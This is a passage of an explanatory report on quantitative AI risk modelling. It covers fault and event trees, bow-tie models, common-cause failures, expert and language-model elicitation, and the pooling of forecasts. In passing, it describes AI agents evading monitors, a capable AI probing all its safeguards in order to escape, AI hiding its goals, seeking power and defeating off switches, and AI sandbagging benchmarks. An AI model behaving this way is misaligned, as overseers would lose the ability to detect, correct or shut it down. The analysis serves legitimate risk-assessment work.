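The first draft of a fault tree is rarely this simple, because the same failure often appears on several branches. The handbook also has a tree equivalent to (A + B + C)·(C + A·B). Either a failed valve or two failed pumps would satisfy both brackets, so the cut sets are the same as before. Suppose each part has an independent 10% chance of failing. The first bracket then has a probability of 27.1% and the second 10.9%. The probability of both is 10.9%, not the 3% we would get by multiplying them, because the same failures can satisfy both brackets.

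Swapping the AND and OR gates and replacing each failure with its absence turns the diagram into a tree for success, in which the valve must open and at least one pump must run. Carlsmith's chain to catastrophe and Soares's chain to survival would be logically equivalent in this way if they used the same events.

A second example in the handbook has probabilities attached. A pump fills a tank in 60 seconds. A pressure switch should then stop the pump, and if it doesn't, a timer should cut the power. If the pump keeps running, the tank bursts. Treating the failures as independent gives these cut sets:

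| Cut set | Chance per million |
|---|---|
| The relay that powers the pump sticks | 30 |
| The tank is defective | 5 |
| The pressure switch and the timer both stick | 0.01 |
| The pressure switch and a second relay both stick | 0.003 |
| The pressure switch and the start switch both stick | 0.003 |

The total is about 35 in a million (the handbook prints 34), and the pump relay accounts for 86% of it. The timer protects against a stuck pressure switch, but nothing protects against a stuck pump relay. Vesely and colleagues report that students' most common mistake is to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch. This skips the step that contains the relay, and so misses most of the risk.

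Adding the probabilities of the cut sets works here because two of them almost never occur together, but it can overstate the total when the probabilities are larger. Epstein and Rauzy's *Can We Trust PSA?* gives the example of a system that fails if any three of its six parts fail, each with a 10% chance. Adding gives 2%, while the exact answer is 1.6%. Software for very large trees also drops the least likely cut sets, which makes the total too low. If it keeps a thousand cut sets at one in a billion each and drops a million at one in 100 billion each, the dropped sets have ten times the total probability of the ones it keeps.

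Epstein and Rauzy compared these shortcuts with exact calculations for 181 accident sequences in one nuclear model and found that the shortcuts gave wrong results for a significant proportion of them. One model isn't enough to establish how common such errors are, but AI risk models seem especially prone to them because they often use large probabilities and there may be very many unlikely routes to disaster.

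### Working forward from an event

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next, with a branch for the success or failure of each safeguard. Suppose an AI agent attempts something harmful, a monitor catches 90% of such attempts, and operators manage to stop 95% of the ones it catches. There are three possible outcomes:

- caught and stopped: 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%
- caught but not stopped: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%
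- never caught: 10%

An attempt can have only one of these outcomes, so the chance of harm is 4.5% + 10%, or 14.5%. The operators' 95% applies only to attempts the monitor has caught.

A bow-tie model joins the two kinds of tree by making the top event of a fault tree the starting point of an event tree. Causes are on the left of the diagram and consequences are on the right. Preventive safeguards are on the paths into the central event, and mitigating safeguards are on the paths out of it. If the left side gives a 2% chance of a harmful attempt this year, the event tree above gives a 0.29% chance of harm.

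Bow-tie users usually call the central event the "top event", even when they care most about its consequences. Readers can therefore easily mistake a 2% probability of the top event for the probability of harm.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If they are independent, the chance is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. That cause alone has a probability of 0.1%, so the answer is:

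0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand

Each safeguard is as reliable as before, but the chance of harm is a thousand times as high. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Reducing shared failures from a tenth of each safeguard's failures to a hundredth would lower the chance of harm to about one in 10,000.

Engineers call this portion the beta factor. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the typical shared causes. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* points out that these can defeat the purpose of having backups. The handbook by Vesely and colleagues describes a system that can fail if a relay and three timers all fail at once, which looks very unlikely. If the timers are identical, one flaw could disable all three, and the system is then only about as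 safe as one that two failures can bring down.

For AI, the shared cause might be a common underlying model, as with the two monitors described earlier, or the AI system itself. Unlike a pump with a pressure switch, a capable AI trying to escape its safeguards could look for a weakness in all of them. The beta factor would then be very hard to estimate, and in the example above it almost entirely determines the answer.

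### What engineers learned from reactors and the Space Shuttle

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident. The accompanying press release put the risk of a fatal injury to someone living near a nuclear plant at one in five billion per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, no earlier regulatory report had been received more harshly.

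After members of Congress raised concerns, the commission appointed seven outside reviewers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised its figures, and had dealt poorly with shared causes of failure, which probably lowered them. But the reviewers were sure that the margins of error were "greatly understated", which they blamed on thin data, shared causes that nobody could quantify, and faulty statistics.

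Science Applications, Inc., an industry contractor that defended the Reactor Safety Study's message about safety, disagreed about the first point but agreed about the second. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small, which meant the study had claimed far too much precision.

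In January 1979 the commission's chair told Congress that the commission no longer considered the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). But it still wanted to use the method more widely, as Lewis and colleagues had recommended. It told its staff they could use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, provided they took the criticisms into account.

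The accident at Three Mile Island soon supported the distinction between the study's useful ranking of dangers and its unreliable total. The study had ranked minor disturbances, small coolant leaks and human error among the important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator did not give them enough priority. All three played a part in the accident, which happened two months after the commission's statement.

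When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost three centuries and expect to lose only one, which should have been a sign that the figure didn't come from experience with rockets.

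### Adapting the trees to AI

In 2016 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They focused on an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. They took the tree's structure from existing writing on the subject and marked where people could intervene. They offered the tree as a basis for later calculations, so its main contribution was to show which events would need probabilities.

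*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that fault trees and event trees need substantial changes before they suit modern AI. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no comparable parts, it can fail in ways its designers never considered, and an update can change its behavior. The paper compares analyzing one to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

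The method therefore starts from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They record their evidence and assumptions as they go, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

Assessors place each risk in a broad band, often covering a factor of ten, instead of giving an exact probability. This is more honest when there is little data, but the uncertainty grows quickly when the bands for a chain of steps are multiplied. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. A range that wide may still be enough to rank two dangers, but it can't show that a system meets a strict safety limit.

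### A bow-tie for loss of control

A bow-tie model that appeared in June 2026 does use exact figures. Its central event is humans losing control, by 2070, of an advanced AI that can pursue its own strategy. Six threats lead to this event, each with two or three preventive safeguards in the way. The modellers multiply the chance that a threat arises by the chance that every safeguard on its path fails, then add up the six results. With their central values, the calculation is:

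| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance all its safeguards fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People use AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
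| Total, before rounding | | | 12.4% |

The modellers also gave each input a lowest and a highest value. They then did 1,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation, the same repeated random sampling that the doom-debate website uses for ranges. The median was 12.8%, and the middle 90% of results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That range is very narrow for a forecast about 2070, mostly because the modellers draw the inputs independently, as the website does. They present the narrowness as a sign of robustness, but the left side of the model has 23 inputs, so independent high and low draws largely cancel. Setting all 23 to their lowest values gives a total of 4.3%, and setting them all to their highest gives 30%.

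The model also assumes that the safeguards on each path fail independently. If they instead failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the chance of them all failing would equal the failure rate of the most reliable safeguard, which is 40% or 45% depending on the path. The total would then rise from 12.4% to about 38%.

Overlap between the threats would lower the total. An AI that hid its real goals, gathered resources and disabled its off switches would fit three rows of the table, but the modellers treat the rows as mutually exclusive and add them. If the six paths always occurred together, the total would be 2.7%, the largest figure for any single path. If they were independent, it would be 11.8%, so adding the rows overstates the total by much only if the overlap is large.

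#### Where the numbers came from

The modellers based their inputs on published work on AI risk, but often had to infer numbers that the sources didn't contain. They note that no direct quotation supports the figure or range they chose for 11 of the 17 preventive safeguards. The 60% failure rate for containment, for example, draws on accounts of role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI, often persuaded a human guard to let it out. Such games may be evidence that persuasion can work, but they can't measure how often real containment would fail.

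The chances that the threats arise have an even larger effect on the total. Setting all six to their lowest or highest values changes the total to 8.2% or 17.9%, a bigger change than from any other group of inputs the modellers tested. The 18% for power-seeking comes partly from the 5% median for extinction in the AI researcher survey. Those researchers had presumably already allowed for safeguards, so the model may count the same protection twice when it applies safeguards to a figure derived from their answers.

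The 20% estimate for hidden goals has a similar weakness. One of its sources gives a 20–40% chance of deception if the AI's goals are wrong, but the model's estimate should not assume this. If the chance of wrong goals were 50%, the source's range would become 10–20%.

The modellers note that their result agrees with expert estimates. This agreement is weak support for the result because several inputs, including Carlsmith's probabilities and the researcher survey, come from those same estimates. A model built from people's overall forecasts is likely to produce a similar result.

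The result also depends on how many safeguards are listed on each path. Weaponization is the least likely threat to arise but makes the second-largest contribution to the total, mainly because it has only two safeguards and the others have three. Adding a third safeguard that fails half the time would halve its contribution. If an analyst thinks of more safeguards for one threat than for another, the first threat will look safer, even if the extra safeguards are minor parts of a protection already listed.

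The modellers found that techniques for giving AI the right goals mattered more than any other group of safeguards they tested, changing the total by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. But they didn't test limits on computing power and model size as a group, although these appear on three of the six paths. Testing these limits together, using the modellers' central values, changes the total by about 12%, so a policymaker who set priorities from the published ranking could overlook the most influential group of safeguards in the model.

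#### The severity score

The right side of the bow-tie shows six possible consequences of a loss of control, each with its own safeguards and a severity from 7 to 10. The modellers report an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and conclude that the safeguards would prevent most of the harm.

The score of 1.85 doesn't support that conclusion because it averages over all futures, including the large majority in which humans keep control and the severity is zero. In the model's formula, the chance of each consequence already includes the roughly 12.8% chance of losing control. If humans lose control, the model's inputs give a 39% chance that AI permanently locks in non-human values, which has a severity of 9. That consequence alone contributes 3.5 to the expected severity given a loss of control, nearly twice the reported score.

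The same inputs give a 23% chance that losing control leads to human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction. Multiplying this by 12.8% gives about a 2.9% chance of one of these outcomes by 2070. For most readers, that figure is probably more useful than the 12.8% or the severity score, though it depends on the same doubtful inputs.

### Disputes about completeness and structure

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risk. One of their main worries was completeness. Any model can include only a few of a vast number of scenarios, and nobody has an objective test for whether those are enough. Participants suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk.

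Nuclear engineers accepted long ago that no tree can be complete. Vesely and colleagues say that a fault tree covers only the causes an analyst finds most credible, and Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that what they left out was small. That is much harder to show for AI, because people tend not to notice missing branches and there are few past accidents to reveal them. An incomplete model also doesn't necessarily give a lower bound. The June model omits many dangers, but its total could still be too high if its threats overlap heavily or its inputs are too pessimistic.

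Experts also disagree about what kind of diagram to use. Some favor Bayesian networks, in which arrows connect related events and each event has a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. These networks can represent shared causes directly, but they need many more numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten possible pairwise links and ten inputs have 45. The 23 inputs on the left side of the June model have 253. Most modellers instead assume that the inputs are independent, even though an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

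Some workshop participants doubted that more detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor. A detailed model can look precise while depending on dozens of guesses. Each number in a simpler model involves more unstated assumptions, but users can at least examine every number.

Most models also describe the risk at a single point in time. Attackers change tactics, defenders respond, and a new AI system can alter the chances at several steps at once. Modellers could build these reactions into the diagram, but standard Bayesian networks don't allow loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Simulations of many interacting attackers and defenders could show this, but would require even more assumptions. It is easier to keep the model simple and revise it whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI. Participants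 generally preferred this to relying on a fixed schedule, but worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

Researchers can't check a whole risk model against past catastrophes, but they can test some of its parts. For instance, they can measure how much an AI system helps novices with one step of an attack and compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. Such a test could reveal a wrong estimate, but it would do little to show whether the model leaves out paths to catastrophe or whether safeguards would fail together.

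Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models with different structures. Two models might disagree widely about the total risk but agree about which safeguard would reduce it most, which may be enough to choose between safeguards. But to decide whether a system is safe to release, a regulator with a fixed risk limit needs to know the total risk, or at least a believable upper bound.

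## Getting numbers for the parts from experts and language models

Nobody has failure records for the steps toward an AI catastrophe, so even a good tree needs numbers from another source. The modellers who built the June bow-tie took theirs from published work, often by inference. Modellers can also use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. This can take several hundred experts and multiple years, as it did for a 1990 risk study of five US nuclear plants (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026).

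SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, published a six-step version for AI in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### From a scenario to a set of parameters

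The modellers begin by choosing attack scenarios, each defined by who carries out the attack, whom it targets and how it works. In their example, this gave 560 combinations. They favored attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine that remained range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

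Next they break each scenario into four parameters:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the total would be about five times as high.

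Success depends on a chain of necessary steps, and the modellers had to decide how finely to divide it. Narrow steps are easier to think about and to match to tests of AI ability. But each split requires the modellers to specify particular methods, and they will miss some that an expert answering a broader question would have allowed for. Experts may also picture different methods for the same narrow step, so the combined numbers might not describe any coherent attack. The modellers therefore avoid splitting a stage further when they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

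The modellers then set a baseline value for each parameter, assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. They draw these values from incident reports, statistics and past cases, and an outside expert reviews them. To test the review, the modellers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was fairly easy, because the reviewer knew that some values might be false and the modellers had moved them by 20 to 65 percentage points. In one case they raised a probability from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. The test shows that a reviewer can catch large errors, but it is little evidence about errors of ten points. It also doesn't show that the original figures were right, and in their own notes the modellers describe the source material for all three as weak.

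The fourth step ties each parameter to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. Touzet and colleagues explain that this link is necessary because a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. For the cyber scenarios, the modellers used Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. They chose five tasks from each, ranging from easy to hard. Once experts have said what each level of ability would mean for attackers, anyone can use a new AI system's score to look up the estimate. The match between parameter and benchmark is sometimes poor. For example, some of the nine attacks depend on deceiving people, but the modellers had no suitable benchmark for this and had to extrapolate from tests of technical skill.

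### The IDEA protocol

The fifth step is to ask experts how much AI changes each parameter. The experts imagine an AI system that solves a particular benchmark task, and anything easier, more than 90% of the time but usually fails at anything harder. Then they estimate the parameter for attackers with full access to that system.

SaferAI collects the answers with the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method whose name stands for its four stages:

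- Investigate: each expert studies the scenario alone and writes down estimates and reasons, so that nobody's first answer depends on who speaks first.
- Discuss: the experts see one another's answers and talk about the largest disagreements. The aim is to share evidence and find out whether people have read the question differently, not to reach agreement.
- Estimate: each expert answers again in private, and may leave the first answer unchanged.
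- Aggregate: the organizers combine the second answers mathematically, since the experts don't have to agree.

For each number, experts give, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits. Starting with the extremes makes people look for reasons why the answer could be low or high before they settle on a number. People who start with a best guess tend to set the limits a little above and below it, which makes the range too narrow. Asking for confidence last also means that experts don't have to give a range for a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, which people often make too narrow. If someone answers 30%, 60%, 40% and "80% confident", the modellers fit a curve that peaks at 40% and puts 20% of the probability outside the range of 30% to 60%.

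Getting these numbers from experts takes a lot of work. One scenario with ten parameters and five levels of AI ability needs 50 estimates, so an expert who answers four questions about each, twice, supplies 400 numbers. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies.

Even with this procedure, some of the answers were strange. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. The ranges weren't very reliable either. An expert who knows that everyone else disagrees should be less certain, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08.

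### From separate estimates to a total

Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Using one expert per round preserves some of the dependence between parameters that the bow-tie's modellers ignored. If one expert gives each of three necessary steps a 50% chance and another gives each 10%, their products are 12.5% and 0.1%, which average 6.3%. Picking an expert at random for each step instead would give an average of 2.7%.

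Other links between the parameters are still missing. More criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but the model treats the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated.

For quantities with no natural upper limit, the highest plausible value has a large effect on the total. The modellers use a curve whose average is:

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

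An expert whose best guess is 50 attackers, with limits of 10 and 1,000, therefore contributes an average of about 202. This example leaves out an earlier step, in which the modellers adjust the limits for the expert's confidence. Two experts with the same best guess can produce very different totals if one gives a wider range.

### A pilot that split into two camps

SaferAI had already tried the idea on a single parameter in a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI from government, academia, think tanks and research labs. Eleven accepted, but some dropped out and two misread the question, so the results for the three hardest tasks come from five people.

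They met online for two hours to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware with an AI system's help. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts worked in two groups and considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, each time assuming that this was the hardest task the AI could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The revised answers were:

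| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

On the hardest task, estimates differed by no more than five points within each group, but the two groups were more than 30 points apart. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought contest puzzles are too tidy to show much about real attacks, and few criminals know how to use AI well.

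The discussions seem to have widened the split between the groups. For the fourth task, the groups' averages were 18 points apart before they talked and 25 points apart afterward. One member of Group B wrote that, because of the discussion, they would think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The organizers had spread people from the same organization across both groups, so there is no obvious reason for the groups to have differed from the start. With so few people, the split could be chance, but the panel's five answers may be closer to two independent opinions. The average for the hardest task is 58%, at least 12 points from every panelist's estimate.

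Discussion did help with misunderstandings. One expert lowered their answer for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. Participants also asked how good the victim's defenses were and how long the criminals had, which the scenario hadn't specified.

Murray and colleagues conclude that more contest-style benchmarks wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the experts differed over what the results mean. They recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without AI.

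### Language models in place of experts

The AIRO dashboard uses language models to estimate the probability of a whole catastrophe, but they can also estimate the parts. The nine cyber scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of the nine humans on the ransomware scenario.

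The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the total is found by multiplying the estimates. If the model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the humans', its total would be an eighth of theirs even if all the probabilities matched. In the actual comparison, the humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

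In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. This was partly because the model's answers included arguments that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but its narrow ranges also lowered the averages. In the earlier example, the best guess was 50 attackers, with limits of 10 and 1,000. If the model's best guess rose to 60 but its limits were 30 and 120, the average would fall from 202 to 65, and AI would appear to reduce the number of attackers by about two thirds even though the best guess had gone up.

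The model also sometimes predicted less danger from an AI that could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent because the imaginary AI could also solve all the easier ones. The humans' totals rose steadily with difficulty, perhaps partly because they saw all five tasks at once and knew their answers should increase.

The model, not a human panel, estimated AI's effect in the other eight scenarios, and one expert checked its figures for implausible values. This weakens the report's finding that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

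Nobody knows whether the human experts are right, so agreement with them is an odd standard. Lorenz and Fritz therefore started with questions that have known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had a panel of five simulated experts predict it from the other systems' scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores missed by 12 to 20. Most of this advantage disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz concealed the systems' names, so the predictions depended on prior information about each system. Using such information is a fair way to predict a benchmark score, but it gives less reason to trust the panels' estimates of how criminals would use an AI that doesn't exist yet.

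The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark and model.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated both of SaferAI's human studies with language models. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average. Opus 4.1's differed by about 13 points and were generally higher. The two human groups differed from each other by about 17 points, so whether a model agrees with experts depends a good deal on which experts it is compared with.

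The repeat of the ransomware study revealed a badly worded question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. When asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five simulated experts on each model started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000, instead of from $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Starting from the product makes the estimate 70% too low, and 70% is also the largest gap in SaferAI's own comparison. The same misreading might explain part of that gap, although SaferAI used a different model and the misreading couldn't explain low estimates of the number of attackers.

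Simulating several experts on one language model adds less variety than using different models. In the first round, simulated experts on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same simulated expert on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the experts saw a summary of one another's arguments, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five answers half a point apart are therefore more like one person's answer repeated five times than a strong consensus. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging the uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the disagreement between models.

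The clearest advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can easily rerun them. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then ran it again with observations from after 2018. The new evidence lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%. Updating a human panel means bringing busy people back together, and they may be reluctant to change their earlier answers much.

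### Forecasts of biological risk

Experts can also estimate the probability of a whole event under several assumptions, without going through a chain of steps. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. The participants then estimated that chance again, supposing that AI had 13 hypothetical capabilities and that different safeguards were in place. The table gives some of the median expert's answers, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

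| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of gene-synthesis orders | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The 0.4% applies only if companies and governments adopt them. The increases for different capabilities can't simply be added together, because an AI that has one capability is likely to have others.

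Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

A person who held both median views would now have to raise their forecast from 0.3% to about 1.5%. The 0.3% also covers futures in which AI doesn't pass the test in early 2026, the question's date. For the two forecasts to be consistent, the chance of passing could be at most 20% (0.3 / 1.5), even if those futures carried no risk.

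In practice, people might resist a fivefold increase. Someone who expected the result after 2030 may have imagined that an AI able to pass so early would be far ahead in other ways too. Others may decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought, which could be a sensible conclusion or an excuse for not raising their estimate. Because the earlier forecast is on record, anyone who changes their mind about what the test means has to explain why.

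The early result is also a reason to distrust the participants' forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their forecasts of epidemics, which depend on different knowledge.

People who accept the same test result can still disagree about how it affects the chance of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses interviews and a forecasting survey to estimate this effect for hypothetical results. Forecasters considered a similar question in 2026, after the organization Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

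A fivefold improvement in a step that every attacker had to complete would multiply the risk by five, other things being equal. A doubling could mean that only a quarter of the risk comes from people who need this help (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters may instead have doubted that success in a trial would carry over to the real world.

Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers, so it's unclear how much of the shift came from the evidence and how much from a wish not to stand out.

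### What better questions can't fix

Careful elicitation can expose an ambiguous question or a hidden disagreement, but it can't add a route to disaster that nobody put in the model. Modellers can partly allow for such routes with a "leak" term, an extra probability that the event happens in some unlisted way. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. They also admit that their scenarios favor familiar attacks, but consider this tolerable because they look only 12 months ahead. This bias would be much harder to justify in a forecast that runs to 2070 or 2100.

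The method also handles extreme losses poorly. The experts' ranges describe their doubt about the average attack, not the variation between attacks. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million. An expert who has only seen ordinary attacks might confidently answer $100,000, and a panel of such experts would agree. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total risk in cases like this, and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

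The benchmark scores could also be too low. Testers may fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would lower the estimates in every scenario, even if the experts judged correctly what each score means. Murray and colleagues expect that as risk models grow, uncertainty about this problem will outweigh uncertainty about any other input.

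The method is meant to cover loss of control too, but SaferAI has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. For loss of control, a world without AI can't serve as a baseline, and there are no past cases from which to count attackers or attempts, so experts would have to rely on judgment for nearly every estimate. Even for cyberattacks, the nine scenarios don't add up to a total risk that a regulator could compare with a limit.

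Some of the estimates can be tested. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions for uplift studies before the results are known. One of its risk models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see that increase. It would be hard to attribute to AI, though, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly. A randomized trial avoids that problem by having some participants work without AI, but each trial can cover only a few of the steps in a risk model.

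## Merging the estimates of several people

However carefully evaluators question a panel, they usually end up with several probabilities for the same event. Most readers want a single figure, so evaluators pool the answers, and the rule they choose can change the result several times over. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. Three common rules treat them all equally:

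- The arithmetic mean adds the answers and divides by five, which gives 12.5%.
- The median is the middle answer, 2%.
- The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is odds of 0.0258, or a probability of 2.5%.

The rules also react differently when one expert's answer changes:

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
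|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 12.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Lowest answer falls to one in a million | 12.5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 20.5% | 2% | 3.8% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. Here, 10 of its 12.5 percentage points come from the expert who said 50%. That is reasonable if one of the five experts is right and nobody knows which. The median limits the effect of typing errors and wild guesses, but also of extreme views held for good reason. The geometric mean of odds responds to both very high and very low answers, so it changes noticeably when a well-informed expert says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. However, a single answer of zero makes the pooled estimate zero, regardless of the other answers.

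Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when various pooling rules give exactly the right probability. The mean is right when each answer assumes a different case and only one case applies. If one expert's 50% assumes no regulation, another's 2% assumes strict regulation, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 26%. The geometric mean of odds is right in narrower circumstances, such as when two experts have separate evidence but both exaggerate it by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1.

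No average is right when experts have separate evidence and report it accurately. Suppose two experts both start at 2%, and each then finds different evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should be more worried than either of them. The correct formula multiplies their odds and divides by the odds they started from:

(1/9 × 1/9) ÷ (1/49) = 49/81, or a probability of about 38%

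Any average would give 10%. In practice, AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so their evidence overlaps and the right answer is probably much closer to 10% than to 38%.

Forecasters sometimes allow for separate evidence by "extremizing", which usually means moving the pooled estimate away from 50%. For rare events this can move the estimate in the wrong direction. If the experts' evidence has moved them up from 2% to a pooled estimate of 10%, the adjustment should move the estimate further up. But a typical adjustment raises the odds of 1/9 to the power of 1.5, which lowers the estimate to 3.6%.

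### Weighting experts by their record

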